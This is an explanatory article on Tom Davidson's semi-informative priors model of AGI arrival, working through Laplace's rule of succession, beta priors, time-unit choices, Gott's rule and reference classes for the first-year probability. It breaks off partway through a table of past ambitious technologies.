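# Semi-informative priors and rule-of-succession models of AGI arrival

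## What does the rule of succession say about AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no more than a human's cost. It could be a single program or a collection of narrower ones that together have the same abilities. Most forecasts of when AGI will arrive are based on what current systems can do, how fast they are improving, and what they still lack. A smaller family of models leaves this out and instead uses how much effort has gone into building AGI, the fact that nobody has built it yet, and how often people have reached comparably ambitious goals. These models treat each year of work, or each fixed percentage increase in research or computing power, as one attempt that could have succeeded.

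The main work on these models is Tom Davidson's 2021 report *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Its central estimate is about an 8% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2036. The simplest model of this kind gives 20% for the same date. That model uses a formula Pierre-Simon Laplace devised about two centuries ago, and its only evidence is the number of years in which people have tried and failed to build AGI. Davidson's model is a corrected version of this formula.

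### A forecaster in isolation

Davidson poses a thought experiment. Someone goes into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, which most accounts treat as the start of AI as a field. Once a year they learn only how much went into AI research, in researcher-years and in computation, and whether anyone has built AGI. They hear nothing about chess programs, machine translation or chatbots. Davidson asks what probability they should give, in 2021, to AGI by some later date.

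This is an outside view, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for a forecast based on how similar cases went, without using the details of the case at hand. A couple planning a new kitchen take the inside view if they list the jobs and add up the days, and the outside view if they ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took. Davidson wants to know what it would be reasonable to believe before looking at the details of AI. He does not claim those details are irrelevant, and a reader can add them afterwards.

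Bayesian statistics treats probabilities as degrees of belief and has a fixed rule for revising them. A prior is what someone believes before seeing a piece of evidence, and a posterior is what they believe afterward. The same distribution can be both. The isolated forecaster's belief in 2021 is a posterior with respect to the decades of failure and a prior with respect to everything the newspapers would have added.

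Davidson chose 2036 as the end date so that readers could compare his figure with an older forecast. In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more. (Davidson gives the claim as "more than 10%", and Open Philanthropy, in a later note on the term, gives it as 10% or more by 2036.) The comparison is loose, though, because the two forecasts define their targets differently. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He meant this to be, for the most part, an easier bar than AGI, since a system could clear it through a few domains such as scientific research. He also held the 10% with only "moderate robustness", but was highly confident that a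 thorough investigation would support a figure of 1%. He reached the 10% largely by the inside view, through long technical conversations with three AI researchers about the remaining obstacles, and a forecaster in isolation has no access to that evidence.

### Laplace's rule and the sunrise

Laplace worked out his rule using a question with the same structure. If all you know about the universe is that the sun has risen on each of the N days so far, how likely is it to rise tomorrow?

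The fraction of past days on which the sun rose cannot be the right probability that it will rise tomorrow when the number of days, N, is small. That fraction is N/N, or 100%, and three sunrises do not justify certainty about a fourth. The same method also fails for anything that has never happened. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to Davidson's report, points out that it would give AGI a zero chance of arriving next year after any number of years without success.

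Laplace instead treated each day as a trial with an unknown chance p of success that is the same every day. This is like tossing a bent coin without knowing how bent it is. You update your estimate of p after each toss, but p itself doesn't change. To express complete ignorance at the start, Laplace gave p a uniform prior, which makes p as likely to lie between 0 and 0.01 as between 0.50 and 0.51, or in any other interval of the same width.

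The rest is a short calculation. It is easiest to do for failures, since failures are what AGI has supplied. If you knew p, the chance of n failures in a row would be (1 − p)^n. You do not know p, so you average this over all its possible values, and the uniform prior weights them equally:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1)

By the same integral, the chance of n + 1 failures in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that the next trial fails, given that the first n have failed:

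chance that the next trial fails = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

chance that the next trial succeeds = 1/(n + 2)

The division works for longer stretches too. After n failures, the chance that the next m trials all fail is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

and that expression produces nearly every number below. When some trials have succeeded, a slightly longer integral gives the general form of the rule, (successes + 1)/(trials + 2). A common way to remember it is to pretend that, before the first real trial, you had already watched two others, one a success and one a failure. The estimate is then just the fraction of successes among everything seen, real and pretended.

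Laplace assumed the Earth was 5,000 years old, which meant 1,826,213 past sunrises and, by the rule of succession, a 1 in 1,826,215 chance that the sun would not rise the next day. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) recount in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that he added a caveat: the figure suits only someone who knows nothing else about why the sun rises, and anyone who understands the mechanism should be far more confident. Many critics ignored this caveat. One objected that, by the same reasoning, a ten-year-old child has an 11/12 chance of living another year, while an eighty-year-old man has a higher chance, 81/82. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion is absurd because we know more about children and old men than their ages. Whether the rule suits AGI will likewise depend on what we know about it beyond how long it has failed to arrive.

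The rule of succession also has the odd implication that AGI is certain to arrive eventually, with only the date left open. Costa (2025) points out a parallel case in *From Hume to Jaynes*: the probability that the sun will rise forever stays at zero, however many sunrises we observe. This is because a uniform prior spreads its weight over a continuum and puts none on the single value p = 1. For AGI, it likewise puts no weight on p = 0, the value at which AGI would never arrive.

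### Sixty-four failures

From 1956 to 2020 there were 64 years of AI research and no AGI. With n = 64 the rule gives a chance of 1/66, about 1.5%, for the next year. For the 16 years to the end of 2036 the chance that every one of them fails is 65/81, or 0.80, so the chance of AGI by then is 1 − 65/81, about 20%. (Davidson prints the product of yearly failure chances with one factor too many, ending at 81/82; it still rounds to 0.8.)

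Each further failure is evidence that p is small, so the yearly probability falls from 1/66 in the first of the 16 years to 1/81 in the last. Applying 1/66 to every year would therefore overstate the total, giving nearly 22%. The decline is slow, since five more years without AGI, to the end of 2025, lower the yearly probability only to 1/71. That leaves about a 14% chance of AGI in the eleven years through 2036. After n failures, the rule gives an even chance of success within the next n + 1 trials. As of 2020, this puts the median arrival date 65 years out, in 2085.

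On this reasoning, a person who knows only the count should give AGI by 2036 a one-in-five chance. That estimate seems plausible and takes little work to calculate, but the same formula gives very poor forecasts for 1956.

### An even chance in the first year

With n = 0, the rule gives a 1/2 chance of success on the first trial. A forecaster who trusted it at Dartmouth would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten, since the chance of ten failures in a row is 1/11.

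The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express ignorance, does little better. Named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, it concentrates its weight near p = 0 and p = 1, on the idea that many events are either almost sure to happen or almost sure not to. It too starts from an even chance on the first trial, but its estimate drops faster, to 1/(2n + 2) after n failures. Davidson notes that it gives AGI an 82% chance of arriving within the first ten years. Updated to 2020, it gives 1/130 for the next year and between 10% and 11% for the next 16 years, which is half of Laplace's figure and not far from Davidson's own 8%. The lower figure is no reason to trust the prior more, because it comes entirely from how fast the estimate falls from a starting point as absurd as Laplace's.

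Davidson argues that the early optimism also inflates later forecasts, so it matters even though nobody in 2021 needs a forecast for 1956. Under Laplace's rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it has not arrived so far. But the isolated forecaster had another reason for doubt before the first annual letter came, because very ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Including that reason from the start lowers the later forecasts too. If the chance for the first year is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 2, an otherwise similar rule gives about 9% for 2036 instead of 20%.

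*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* shows the same fault by applying the rule to two other unprecedented events. For 1950, the first year after a second country had acquired nuclear weapons, the rule would have given a 50% chance of nuclear war. In 2003 it would have given the Gherkin, then a new London skyscraper, a 50% chance of collapsing within the year. In each case people already had good reasons for a much lower number, but the rule assumes no prior knowledge and so leaves those reasons out. This error nearly always makes the estimated chance of the unprecedented event too high.

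### Years, months and days

Using one year as the length of a trial is arbitrary, since AI research is continuous and one could as well count months. The choice changes the forecast for the early period, because Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, however long it is. The chance of AGI within ten years of Dartmouth is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly trials. In the table, the ten-year figures for two-year, one-year and one-month trials are Davidson's, and the others use the same formula.

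| Length of one trial | AGI within ten years, as of 1956 | AGI by 2036, after 64 years of failure | Chance, as of 1956, of 64 years of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 83% | 19.5% | 3.0% |
| One year | 91% | 19.8% | 1.5% |
| One month | 99% | 20.0% | 0.13% |
| One day | 99.97% | 20.0% | 0.004% |

The middle column hardly changes. Suppose each year contains k trials. After T years of failure, the chance that the next t years also bring only failure is (kT + 1)/(kT + kt + 1). The two 1s come from the uniform prior, and without them k would cancel. When T = 0, the chance of continued failure is 1/(kt + 1), which becomes as small as you like if each year is divided into enough trials. Once kT is large, the 1s are negligible and the chance is close to T/(T + t), which is 0.8 for T = 64 and t = 16. The chance of success is then about 20%. Even with 16-year trials, and so only four failures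 on record, it is 1/6, or 17%.

Davidson announced his work on the Effective Altruism Forum in a post titled *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021). In the comments, the forecaster Nuño Sempere defended the plain Laplace rule. He wrote that the unit problem was interesting but ends up not mattering once a bit of time has passed. Assuming AGI had not arrived by 2028, he applied the rule to the period from 2028 to 2036, first in years and then in days, and got about 10% both times. (He held the yearly chance fixed at its 2028 value; letting it fall as the rule requires gives 9.9%.) Since 10% is well within Davidson's range of 1% to 18%, he asked whether Laplace's estimate was really too high.

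Davidson agreed about the unit, but said the choice stops mattering only once so much time has passed that Laplace's rule gives a high probability that AGI would already have happened. As the last column of the table shows, the versions of the rule that agree about 2036 all gave the field's actual history a chance of 3% or less, and the daily version gave it about 1 in 23,000. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right. As for the 10%, Sempere had compared figures that rest on different assumptions. Davidson's 8% assumes only that there was no AGI by the end of 2020. If there is none by 2028, as Sempere supposed, it drops to about 4%, less than half of what Laplace's rule gives. The top of Davidson's range would drop to 9%, and it would be that high only because he expected research inputs to grow faster than they had in the past.

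One of Sempere's two further objections was that an even chance in the first year was perhaps not so far from what people believed, given how optimistic the Dartmouth organisers were. They proposed that ten men work for two months, and expected a significant advance on "one or more" problems such as getting machines to use language and form abstractions, which is much less than AGI. Davidson doubted that they would have said 50% for a year or over 90% for a decade, and thought those numbers would have been too high even if they had. He accepted that their optimism is some reason to start with a higher probability than one otherwise would.

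The other objection is more serious. If you lower the probability of AGI because it is a "highly ambitious" goal, and then lower it again for 65 years of failure, you may be counting one fact twice, since the failures are how we know the goal is ambitious. Davidson replied that the label would have fitted in 1956, because anyone could see then that AGI could automate nearly all labour. That seems right about the label, but it is less clear that someone writing in 2021 can choose a starting probability as if the intervening decades had not happened. Davidson conceded that his knowledge of them may have lowered his numbers. If so, his forecast is too low, though that would not justify the 50%.

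Davidson also offered an argument against Laplace's rule that does not depend on intuitions about ambitious projects. Suppose you are 80% confident in the rule and give the other 20% to the view that AGI is impossible. If AGI is impossible, 64 failures were certain, while Laplace's rule gave them a 1 in 65 chance. After those failures, the weight on impossibility rises from 20% to about 94%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is roughly 1%. (Davidson's comment gives 92% and 1.6%, a small error that does not affect the argument.) Laplace's rule therefore gives its 20% forecast only if it is not weighed against a more pessimistic hypothesis. With a rule that starts at 1 in 100 instead, the 64 failures are much less surprising, so the weight on impossibility rises only to 29%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 6.3%, higher than with Laplace's rule even though the starting probability was lower.

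### A version without a unit

The rule's dependence on the choice of time unit can be removed without changing anything else. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates the problem with two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gives a 2/3 chance that the next decade will also be quiet. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. They use the same data and the same rule, but they started with different beliefs without noticing. The first began with a 1/2 chance that a decade would pass quietly, and the second with 1/11.

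The remedy is to stop chopping time into trials. Sevilla and Erdil model events as arriving at some unknown average rate, so many per unit of time, and look for a prior over that rate which stays the same when the unit changes from years to days. Only one shape does this, a density proportional to 1 divided by the rate. When at least one event is on record it gives sensible answers. With none on record it breaks down and returns a 100% chance that nothing will ever happen, which for AGI is the case that matters. They fill the gap by taking Laplace's rule and letting the trials shrink towards zero length, an idea they credit to Eric Neyman. After T years without a success, the chance of a further t years without one is then

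1/(1 + t/T)

which is T/(T + t) again, the value towards which the middle column of the table was heading. A second route, through a simplified form of Solomonoff induction (a theory of prediction that favours hypotheses with short descriptions), leads to the same expression. For AGI the answer is 20% on the nose.

A third way to derive the formula, made famous by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, is to assume that the present moment is equally likely to fall anywhere between the start of AI research and the arrival of AGI. If AI research began T years ago, the chance that AGI arrives within t more years is then t/(T + t). A commenter on Davidson's post, avturchin, raised Gott's argument and pointed out a weakness in the assumption, which is that people who ask when AGI will arrive are not spread evenly over that period. If their number grows exponentially, half of them live within the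 last doubling before AGI, so a typical asker should expect AGI sooner than the formula implies.

The unit-free rule resolves the seismologists' disagreement but not the first-year problem. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that their version still counts one success that never happened, so it is too aggressive wherever Laplace's rule is. They advise against using it when the record is much shorter than the forecast period. After one year of failure to build AGI, the rule gives an even chance of success in the following year, and after 30 years of failure, it gives an even chance in the following 30. Davidson calls this property scale invariance. He finds it reasonable late in a long search, when the length of the search has become the main reason for doubt, but unreasonable near the beginning, when the difficulty of the goal should count for more than one year of failure.

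So the rule is safe once the record of failure is long enough to outweigh whatever one believed beforehand. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* gives the survival of Christianity as a plausible case, since the main reason to expect it to last is that it has lasted so long. Whether 64 years is long enough for AGI depends on how long a sensible person in 1956 would have expected AGI to take. If they would have expected ten years, the failures outweigh the starting belief and 20% is about right. If they would have expected three hundred, 64 years of failure is roughly what they would have predicted, and the forecast for 2036 rests mostly on the starting belief, which neither version of Laplace's rule lets the forecaster choose.

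## How does a semi-informative prior work?

Laplace's rule sets the starting probability at 50%. A semi-informative prior uses the same calculation but lets the forecaster choose that number and three others. Davidson calls it semi-informative because the forecaster bases these choices on common sense and the record of comparable projects, whereas Laplace and Jeffreys wanted priors with as few assumptions as possible.

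### The four inputs

The first-trial probability is the chance of success you give to the first trial. Roughly, it measures how easy you thought AGI would be before anyone tried to build it. Laplace's value is 1/2. Davidson's central value for a one-year trial is 1/300, which he bases on how long other ambitious goals took.

The number of virtual successes sets how fast the estimate falls as failures accumulate. Laplace's rule starts with two virtual trials, one success and one failure. The Jeffreys prior starts with half a success and half a failure, so real failures outweigh it sooner. The first-trial probability is always the share of successes among the virtual trials. Starting at 1/300 with one virtual success is therefore equivalent to having already seen one success and 299 failures, so 64 real failures lower the estimate only to 1/364.

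The start date and the trial unit determine how many failures there have been. The 64 failures and 16 further trials used so far come from counting calendar years from 1956. If a trial is instead a 1% increase in research or computing power, the forecaster also needs data on past growth and a guess about future growth.

To see which input mattered most, Davidson varied them one at a time and left the others at Laplace's values. Reducing the number of virtual successes from one to one half lowered the probability of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 11%. Start dates between 1800 and 2000 gave probabilities from 7% to 43%. Reducing the first-trial probability from 1/2 to 1/10,000 lowered the result from 20% to less than 0.2%, and no other input could bring the forecast close to zero. Davidson does not trust these numbers, since most of them still assume a first-trial probability of 1/2.

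### From a uniform prior to a beta prior

Laplace's uniform prior belongs to a family called beta distributions. A beta distribution over p, the unknown chance of success per trial, has a density proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

where a and b are the numbers of pretend successes and failures. Setting both to 1 gives the uniform prior, and setting both to 1/2 gives the Jeffreys prior. The average value of p, which is also the chance you should give to the next trial, is a/(a + b).

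Statisticians like this family because updating it only requires counting. If the chance of success is p, the chance of failure is 1 − p, so Bayes' rule multiplies the density by 1 − p after each failure. This adds one to b and leaves a unchanged. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is a/(a + b + n).

To write this in terms of the inputs, let v be the number of virtual successes and 1/N the first-trial probability. Then a = v, and since a/(a + b) must equal 1/N, a + b = vN. Substituting gives

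chance that the next trial succeeds = v/(vN + n) = 1/(N + n/v)

When N = 2, this formula gives Laplace's 1/(n + 2) if v = 1 and the Jeffreys prior's 1/(2n + 2) if v = 1/2.

The two terms in the denominator are separate reasons for doubt. N is the difficulty you expected at the outset, and n/v is what the failures have added. Suppose a traveller with one virtual success arrives in an unfamiliar country, and it doesn't rain for the first ten days. If they began with a 1/2 chance of rain on any given day, the ten dry days lower it to 1/12. If they expected a desert and began with 1/50, the same ten days hardly surprise them and lower the chance only to 1/60.

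### The working formula

For most of his calculations Davidson uses one virtual success, and then the chance of success over a longer period takes a simple form. After n failures the next trial fails with probability (N + n − 1)/(N + n). If it does fail, the one after it fails with probability (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and so on. In the product of m such fractions, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves

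chance that the next m trials all fail = (N − 1 + n)/(N − 1 + n + m)

chance of at least one success in the next m trials = m/(N − 1 + n + m)

For N = 300, n = 64 and m = 16, this is 16/379, or 4.2%. For N = 100, it is 16/179, or 8.9%. The table compares these with Laplace's rule and a more pessimistic start, and includes the forecast each forecaster would have made in 1956 for the first 16 years.

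| First-trial probability | AGI within 16 years, as of 1956 | Chance for the next year, after 64 failures | AGI by 2036, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 1/66 | 20% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 1/164 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 1/364 | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1/1064 | 1.5% |

Sixty-four years of failure cut Laplace's 16-year forecast by almost four-fifths, but they cut the forecast that starts at 1/300 by less than a fifth. In this model, the long record of failure, which people often cite as a reason to think AGI must be far off, greatly lowers an optimistic starting estimate but barely changes a moderate one. A forecaster who ends up at 1% or 2% for AGI by 2036 does so almost entirely because of what they believed before the first failure.

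The formula depends on N and n only through their sum. With one virtual success, a forecaster who started at 1/10 and has seen ten failures gives the next trial the same chance of success as one who started at 1/20 and has seen none, and the two will update identically on later trials. An earlier start date therefore has the same effect as a lower first-trial probability, so a forecaster who is unsure whether to count some early years of effort can leave them out and use a slightly lower first-trial probability instead.

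### The median wait and the long tail

Before any failures, the chance of success within m trials is m/(N − 1 + m), which reaches one half when m = N − 1. A forecaster who starts at 1/300 therefore gives even odds that AGI takes more than 299 years. Most people find it easier to say whether AGI seemed like a fifty-year project or a three-hundred-year one than to estimate the probability for a single year, so this conversion helps them choose a first-trial probability.

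After n failures, the median remaining wait is N − 1 + n trials, so each failed year lengthens that wait by one year and moves the median date two years later. Someone who started at 1/300 in 1956 would have had a median of about 2255. By the end of 2020, it would have moved to 2383.

The full distribution over the waiting time also has a short formula. With one virtual success, the chance that trial number k is the first to succeed is

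(N − 1)/((N + k − 2)(N + k − 1))

Statisticians call this a beta-geometric distribution. If p were known, the wait would follow a geometric distribution, like the number of tosses of a biased coin until the first head. Because p is unknown, we average over a beta distribution for it. The chance that the wait ends on a given trial is highest for the first trial and falls to about a quarter of that value by the median. This is partly because a later trial happens only if all the earlier ones fail, and partly because those failures would have lowered the estimate of p.

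For large k, the chance falls only with the square of k, so the distribution has a long tail. Starting at 1/300 with one virtual success leaves a 20% chance that AGI takes more than 1,200 years of effort and a 3% chance that it takes more than 10,000. With half a virtual success, those figures rise to 33% and 12%. The average wait is infinite in both cases, so the median is the better figure to quote. Davidson has no strong intuitions about probabilities this far out and finds this range broadly acceptable.

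The long tail makes the model a poor fit for anyone who believes in a deadline. Suppose someone in 1956 had been 90% sure that AGI would arrive within 100 years. The model matches that belief only if N − 1 is about 11, but this puts half of the total probability in the first 11 years, so the model cannot spread the 90% evenly over the century. Davidson recommends a different distribution, such as a uniform one, for people with good reason to set an end date.

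### How fast should failures lower the estimate?

The number of virtual successes expresses how confident you are in the first-trial probability. Suppose two forecasters both start at 1/100. One has studied dozens of similar projects, all of which had about a 1% chance per year. The other thinks AGI might be easy or might be nearly hopeless, and 1/100 is only the average of those possibilities. After 50 years of failure, the first should hardly lower their estimate, but the second should lower it a lot because the failures are strong evidence against the easy case. The table shows both updates and the resulting forecasts for 2036.

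| Virtual successes | Chance for the next year after 50 failures, from 1/100 | After 100 failures, from 1/100 | AGI by 2036, from 1/100 | AGI by 2036, from 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/600 | 1/1100 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 1/200 | 1/300 | 6.4% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 1/150 | 1/200 | 8.9% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 1/125 | 1/150 | 11% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 1/105 | 1/110 | 14% | 5.1% |

Davidson settles on a range of 0.5 to 1, mostly by asking which of these reactions looks sensible. If the yearly chance is 1 in 100, 50 years without success are more likely than not, so a fall to 1/600 is far too large. A hundred years without success has only about a 37% chance, which is surprising enough that a fall to 1/110 is too small. He finds the row for 1 most reasonable, then the row for 0.5, and would be surprised if many readers wanted a value far outside 0.5 to 2.

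He has two weaker reasons for using one virtual success. First, he thinks very small values of p should be the most likely, so that p has a better chance of being below 1/10,000 than of falling in the next interval of the same width. That rules out using more than one virtual success, because the density would then fall to zero as p approaches zero. Second, using exactly one is convenient because the median wait is N − 1 trials only in that case.

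The number of virtual successes is a matter of judgment, but it has little effect on the forecast for 2036. Within the preferred range, the forecast varies from 3.6% to 4.2% with a first-trial probability of 1/300, and from 6.4% to 8.9% with 1/100. Even the second range overstates the difference. A forecaster who chose 1/100 because it gives an even chance of AGI within a century would need a first-trial probability nearer 1/50 to keep that chance with half a virtual success. The 2036 forecast would then be 8.0%, less than a point below 8.9%. The choice matters more for later dates. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, going from one virtual success to half of one lowers the forecast for 2100 from 33% to 23%.

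Davidson decided against fixing the total number of pretend trials instead of the number of pretend successes, because the first-trial probability would then set both the starting estimate and the number of pretend successes. With 20 pretend trials, 20 real failures lower a starting estimate of 1/2 to 1/4 and a starting estimate of 1/500 to 1/1000. Both estimates halve, although 20 failures in a row are very unlikely at even odds and expected at 1 in 500. If the number of pretend successes is instead held at 10, the second estimate moves only from 1/500 to 1/502.

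### Years or months

Laplace's rule gives different forecasts depending on the unit of time used for a trial. Adjusting the first-trial probability to the length of the trial fixes this. The simplest way is to choose the chance of success over a fixed period, such as Davidson's example of 10% in the first 20 years.

With yearly trials and one virtual success, a 10% chance of AGI in the first 20 years means that 20/(N − 1 + 20) = 0.1, so N − 1 = 180. After 64 failures, the chance of AGI in the next 16 years is 16/(180 + 64 + 16), or 6.2%. With monthly trials, the first 20 years contain 240 trials, so N − 1 = 2,160. After 768 failures, the chance of AGI in the next 192 trials is 192/(2,160 + 768 + 192). Every number in the fraction is 12 times its yearly equivalent, so the answer is again 6.2%. With other numbers of virtual successes, the match is not exact, but the difference becomes negligible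 once the trials are short.

It follows that one can drop the trials altogether. Let M be the median wait expected at the outset, in years, and T the years of failure so far. As the trials shrink, the chance of success in the next t years becomes

t/(M + T + t)

Sevilla and Erdil's unit-free rule is the same expression with M = 0. The semi-informative prior treats the record as if people had spent M more years trying and failing.

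### Carnap's rule and the Pareto distribution

Little of this mathematics is new, as Davidson acknowledges. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed a rule of prediction, called c*, that starts from a statement's "logical width", the share of logical possibilities in which it is true. If a trial can turn out in N equally basic ways and only one of them is a success, Carnap's rule amounts to one pretend observation of each, and after n failures it gives success a chance of 1/(N + n). This is the semi-informative prior with one virtual success. Carnap wanted to obtain N by analysing a language, but that can't show how many basic ways a year of AI research can turn out. Davidson instead gets N from history and judgment. He says he searched only briefly for earlier work that treated the start date and the trial unit as inputs to be chosen, and found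 none.

A closer predecessor had AGI in view from the start. Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, argued for a Pareto distribution, a power law in which the chance of waiting at least another t years after T years is

(T/(T + t))^a

for some exponent a. With a = 1, this is the unit-free Laplace rule again. One of their three arguments is in fact Laplace's rule, applied to an event with an unknown constant chance per unit of time. The other two come from dimensional analysis (working out from units alone how quantities can depend on each other) and from stable distributions, which keep their shape when independent quantities are added together.

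The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released the working paper with a notice, *New Paper*, which applies the distribution to the time when we will have a clear idea of how much progress is still needed, not to the arrival of AGI itself. It compares AGI to an aircraft that starts taxiing to the runway some time before it takes off. That earlier time is a sensible target for a forecast based on so little evidence. Davidson makes the same point about a large settlement on Mars, which anyone can rule out for the next few years because the preparations would be visible long in advance. A prior based only on elapsed time is better suited to forecasting when those preparations first appear than when the settlement does. Davidson nevertheless forecasts AGI directly, and accepts that his probabilities for the next few years are too high as a result.

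In simulations, Davidson found that Pareto distributions are special cases of his framework, with the exponent a corresponding to the number of virtual successes. He also found that every semi-informative prior comes to resemble a Pareto distribution once the failures outweigh the starting belief (when n/v is much larger than N). Under Laplace's rule, the failures had done so by about 1970. For a forecaster who starts at 1/300 with one virtual success, that would take thousands of years of failure, so this forecaster's estimates for the coming decades differ clearly from those of a Pareto distribution.

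### Gott's rule and its critics

Under Gott's rule, the everyday version of this reasoning, a thing that has lasted T years has an even chance of lasting at least another T. Gott thought of it in 1969 at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He reasoned that nothing was special about the time of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that the visit came in the middle half of the Wall's life. In that case, the Wall had between 2 years 8 months and 24 years left. It came down in 1989, 20 years after his visit. Gott later applied the method to Stonehenge, the Soviet Union, the journal *Nature* and the human species.

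The physicist Carlton Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, found two errors in Gott's argument. First, Gott goes from a statement about where a random visit falls within a lifetime of a given length to one about how long the lifetime is, given the age, without the prior over lifetimes that this step needs. Second, he overlooks that finding the Wall still standing is already some evidence that it is the kind of thing that lasts, since a visit at a truly random time would most likely come before it went up or after it came down. Caves shows that Gott's fractions are right, whatever the prior, for someone who knows that a thing exists but not how old it is. Once they learn its age, they are no longer at an arbitrary point in its life, and the argument does not apply.

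His counterexamples to Gott's rule are hard to answer. In one, you knock at the wrong door and find a woman celebrating her 50th birthday. The rule gives her a 1/2 chance of living past 100 and a 1/3 chance of living past 150. In another, kidnappers lock you in a room with a timer that releases poison gas after 30 minutes, and it has been running for 20. The rule gives a 2/3 chance that you have at least ten minutes left, even though you know you have exactly ten.

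Caves replaces Gott's rule with a procedure that starts from prior beliefs about something's total duration, rules out every duration it has already outlived, and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. Applying this procedure to the semi-informative prior gives the same answer as the working formula, without using trials. A forecaster who starts at 1/300 assigns an 82.4% chance to more than 64 years without AGI and a 78.9% chance to more than 80. The difference, 3.5 percentage points, is the chance that AGI arrives between year 64 and year 80. Dividing it by the 82.4% that remains after 64 years gives 4.2%.

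Caves also worked out which prior would make Gott's rule correct. Its density is inversely proportional to the square of the total duration, and it suits someone who cannot identify any time scale for the thing in question. In the birthday party example, the time scale is a human lifetime. For AGI, it is how long the forecaster thinks such an ambitious project should take, so Gott's rule is right only for a forecaster with no view on that.

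In the birthday and timer cases, Gott's rule makes long survival too likely. Davidson worries about the opposite error. He has two reasons to think that reasoning "it has lasted Y years, so expect about another Y" usually underestimates how long a thing will last. For the period without AGI, that would mean overestimating the chance that AGI arrives soon. The first reason is the same problem that gives Laplace's rule an even chance of success on the first trial, which is that the rule ignores what we already know. We know before a building goes up that most buildings last much longer than a few months, so we shouldn't expect one that has stood for a month to stand for only one more.

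His other reason is that half a virtual success is as defensible as a whole one. With half, he says, we should expect to wait another 2Y years. That figure is the reciprocal of the chance of success in the next year, and the median wait is longer, at 3Y. After 64 years without AGI, and with no allowance for difficulty at the outset, going from one virtual success to half moves the median arrival date from 2084 to 2212.

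## What do past ambitious goals say about the chance of success in the first year?

The first-trial probability has the largest effect on the forecast and is the hardest of the four inputs to estimate. Davidson bases his estimate on reference classes, sets of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect. His range is 1/1000 to 1/100, and his best guess is 1/300. He considers all the arguments behind that range fairly weak, and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three in either direction, perhaps more.

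A blog post that Open Philanthropy published alongside the report explains the reasoning in everyday terms. The isolated forecaster would still know that a well-funded scientific field explicitly aims to build AGI, and that scientific research has produced many impressive technologies over the last few centuries. They would also know that AGI would be hugely transformative, and that developments on that scale are very rare. The report uses reference classes to try to work out how much the record of science should raise the estimate and how much the rarity of such developments should lower it.

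### From a track record to a yearly chance

Davidson lists several reference classes, estimates what first-trial probability would suit the members of each, and informally weights these estimates by how relevant each class seems to AGI. One could also weight them with a formula.

Turning a class into a first-trial probability takes a conversion, because history rarely supplies a first-year success rate. So few ambitious projects succeed in their first year that, as Epoch AI notes, there is not enough data to estimate the rate directly. It is easier to judge how often such projects succeed over several decades. Suppose you think a field like AI research has a 25% chance of reaching its goal within 100 years. With one virtual success, the chance of success within the first Y years is Y/(N − 1 + Y), so

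100/(N − 1 + 100) = 0.25

N − 1 + 100 = 400

N = 301

which is 1/300, near enough. For any period of Y years and any chance q of success within it, the same steps give

N = 1 + Y(1 − q)/q

In this model, the yearly chance of success falls with every failure, from 1/301 in the first year to 1/400 in the hundredth. Dividing 25% by 100 years gives 1/400, which is therefore too low for the first year.

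Davidson illustrates the procedure with made-up data. If researchers solve a quarter of hard computer science problems within 20 years, the formula gives a first-trial probability of 1/61. If scientific fields have more than a 5% chance of reaching an ambitious milestone within 50 years, the probability should be above 1/951, or roughly 1/1000. If a technology that automates as much as AGI arrives less than once a century, it should be below 1/100. Someone who sees AGI as a large collection of computer science problems might give the 1/61 little weight and settle on a probability between 1/1000 and 1/100.

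He chose the four classes because he could get a somewhat meaningful number from each, so they are not necessarily the most relevant.

### Eleven successes

Davidson most trusts the class of ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific or engineering field is explicitly trying to build. He counts a technology as feasible if a large share of experts think it will eventually be possible and a reasonable share think it may be possible within decades. In a supplement to the report, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, he lists examples of what such fields have achieved. The table orders them by duration.

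| Advance | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 1930, strong nuclear force unknown | 1945, first bomb | 15 |
| Understanding of DNA | 1927, its components unknown | 1957, relationship between DNA, RNA and proteins | 30 |
| Antibiotics | 1900, treatment mostly by folklore | 1962, most of today's classes on the market | 62 |
| Flight | 1900, no sustained powered flight | 1969, moon landing and jumbo jet | 69 |
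| Computing | 1945, first general-purpose digital computer | 2015, over 3 billion internet users | 70 |
| Particle physics | 1895, electron unknown | 1970, standard model | 75 |
| Electrification of the US and Britain | 1880 | 1960 | 80 |
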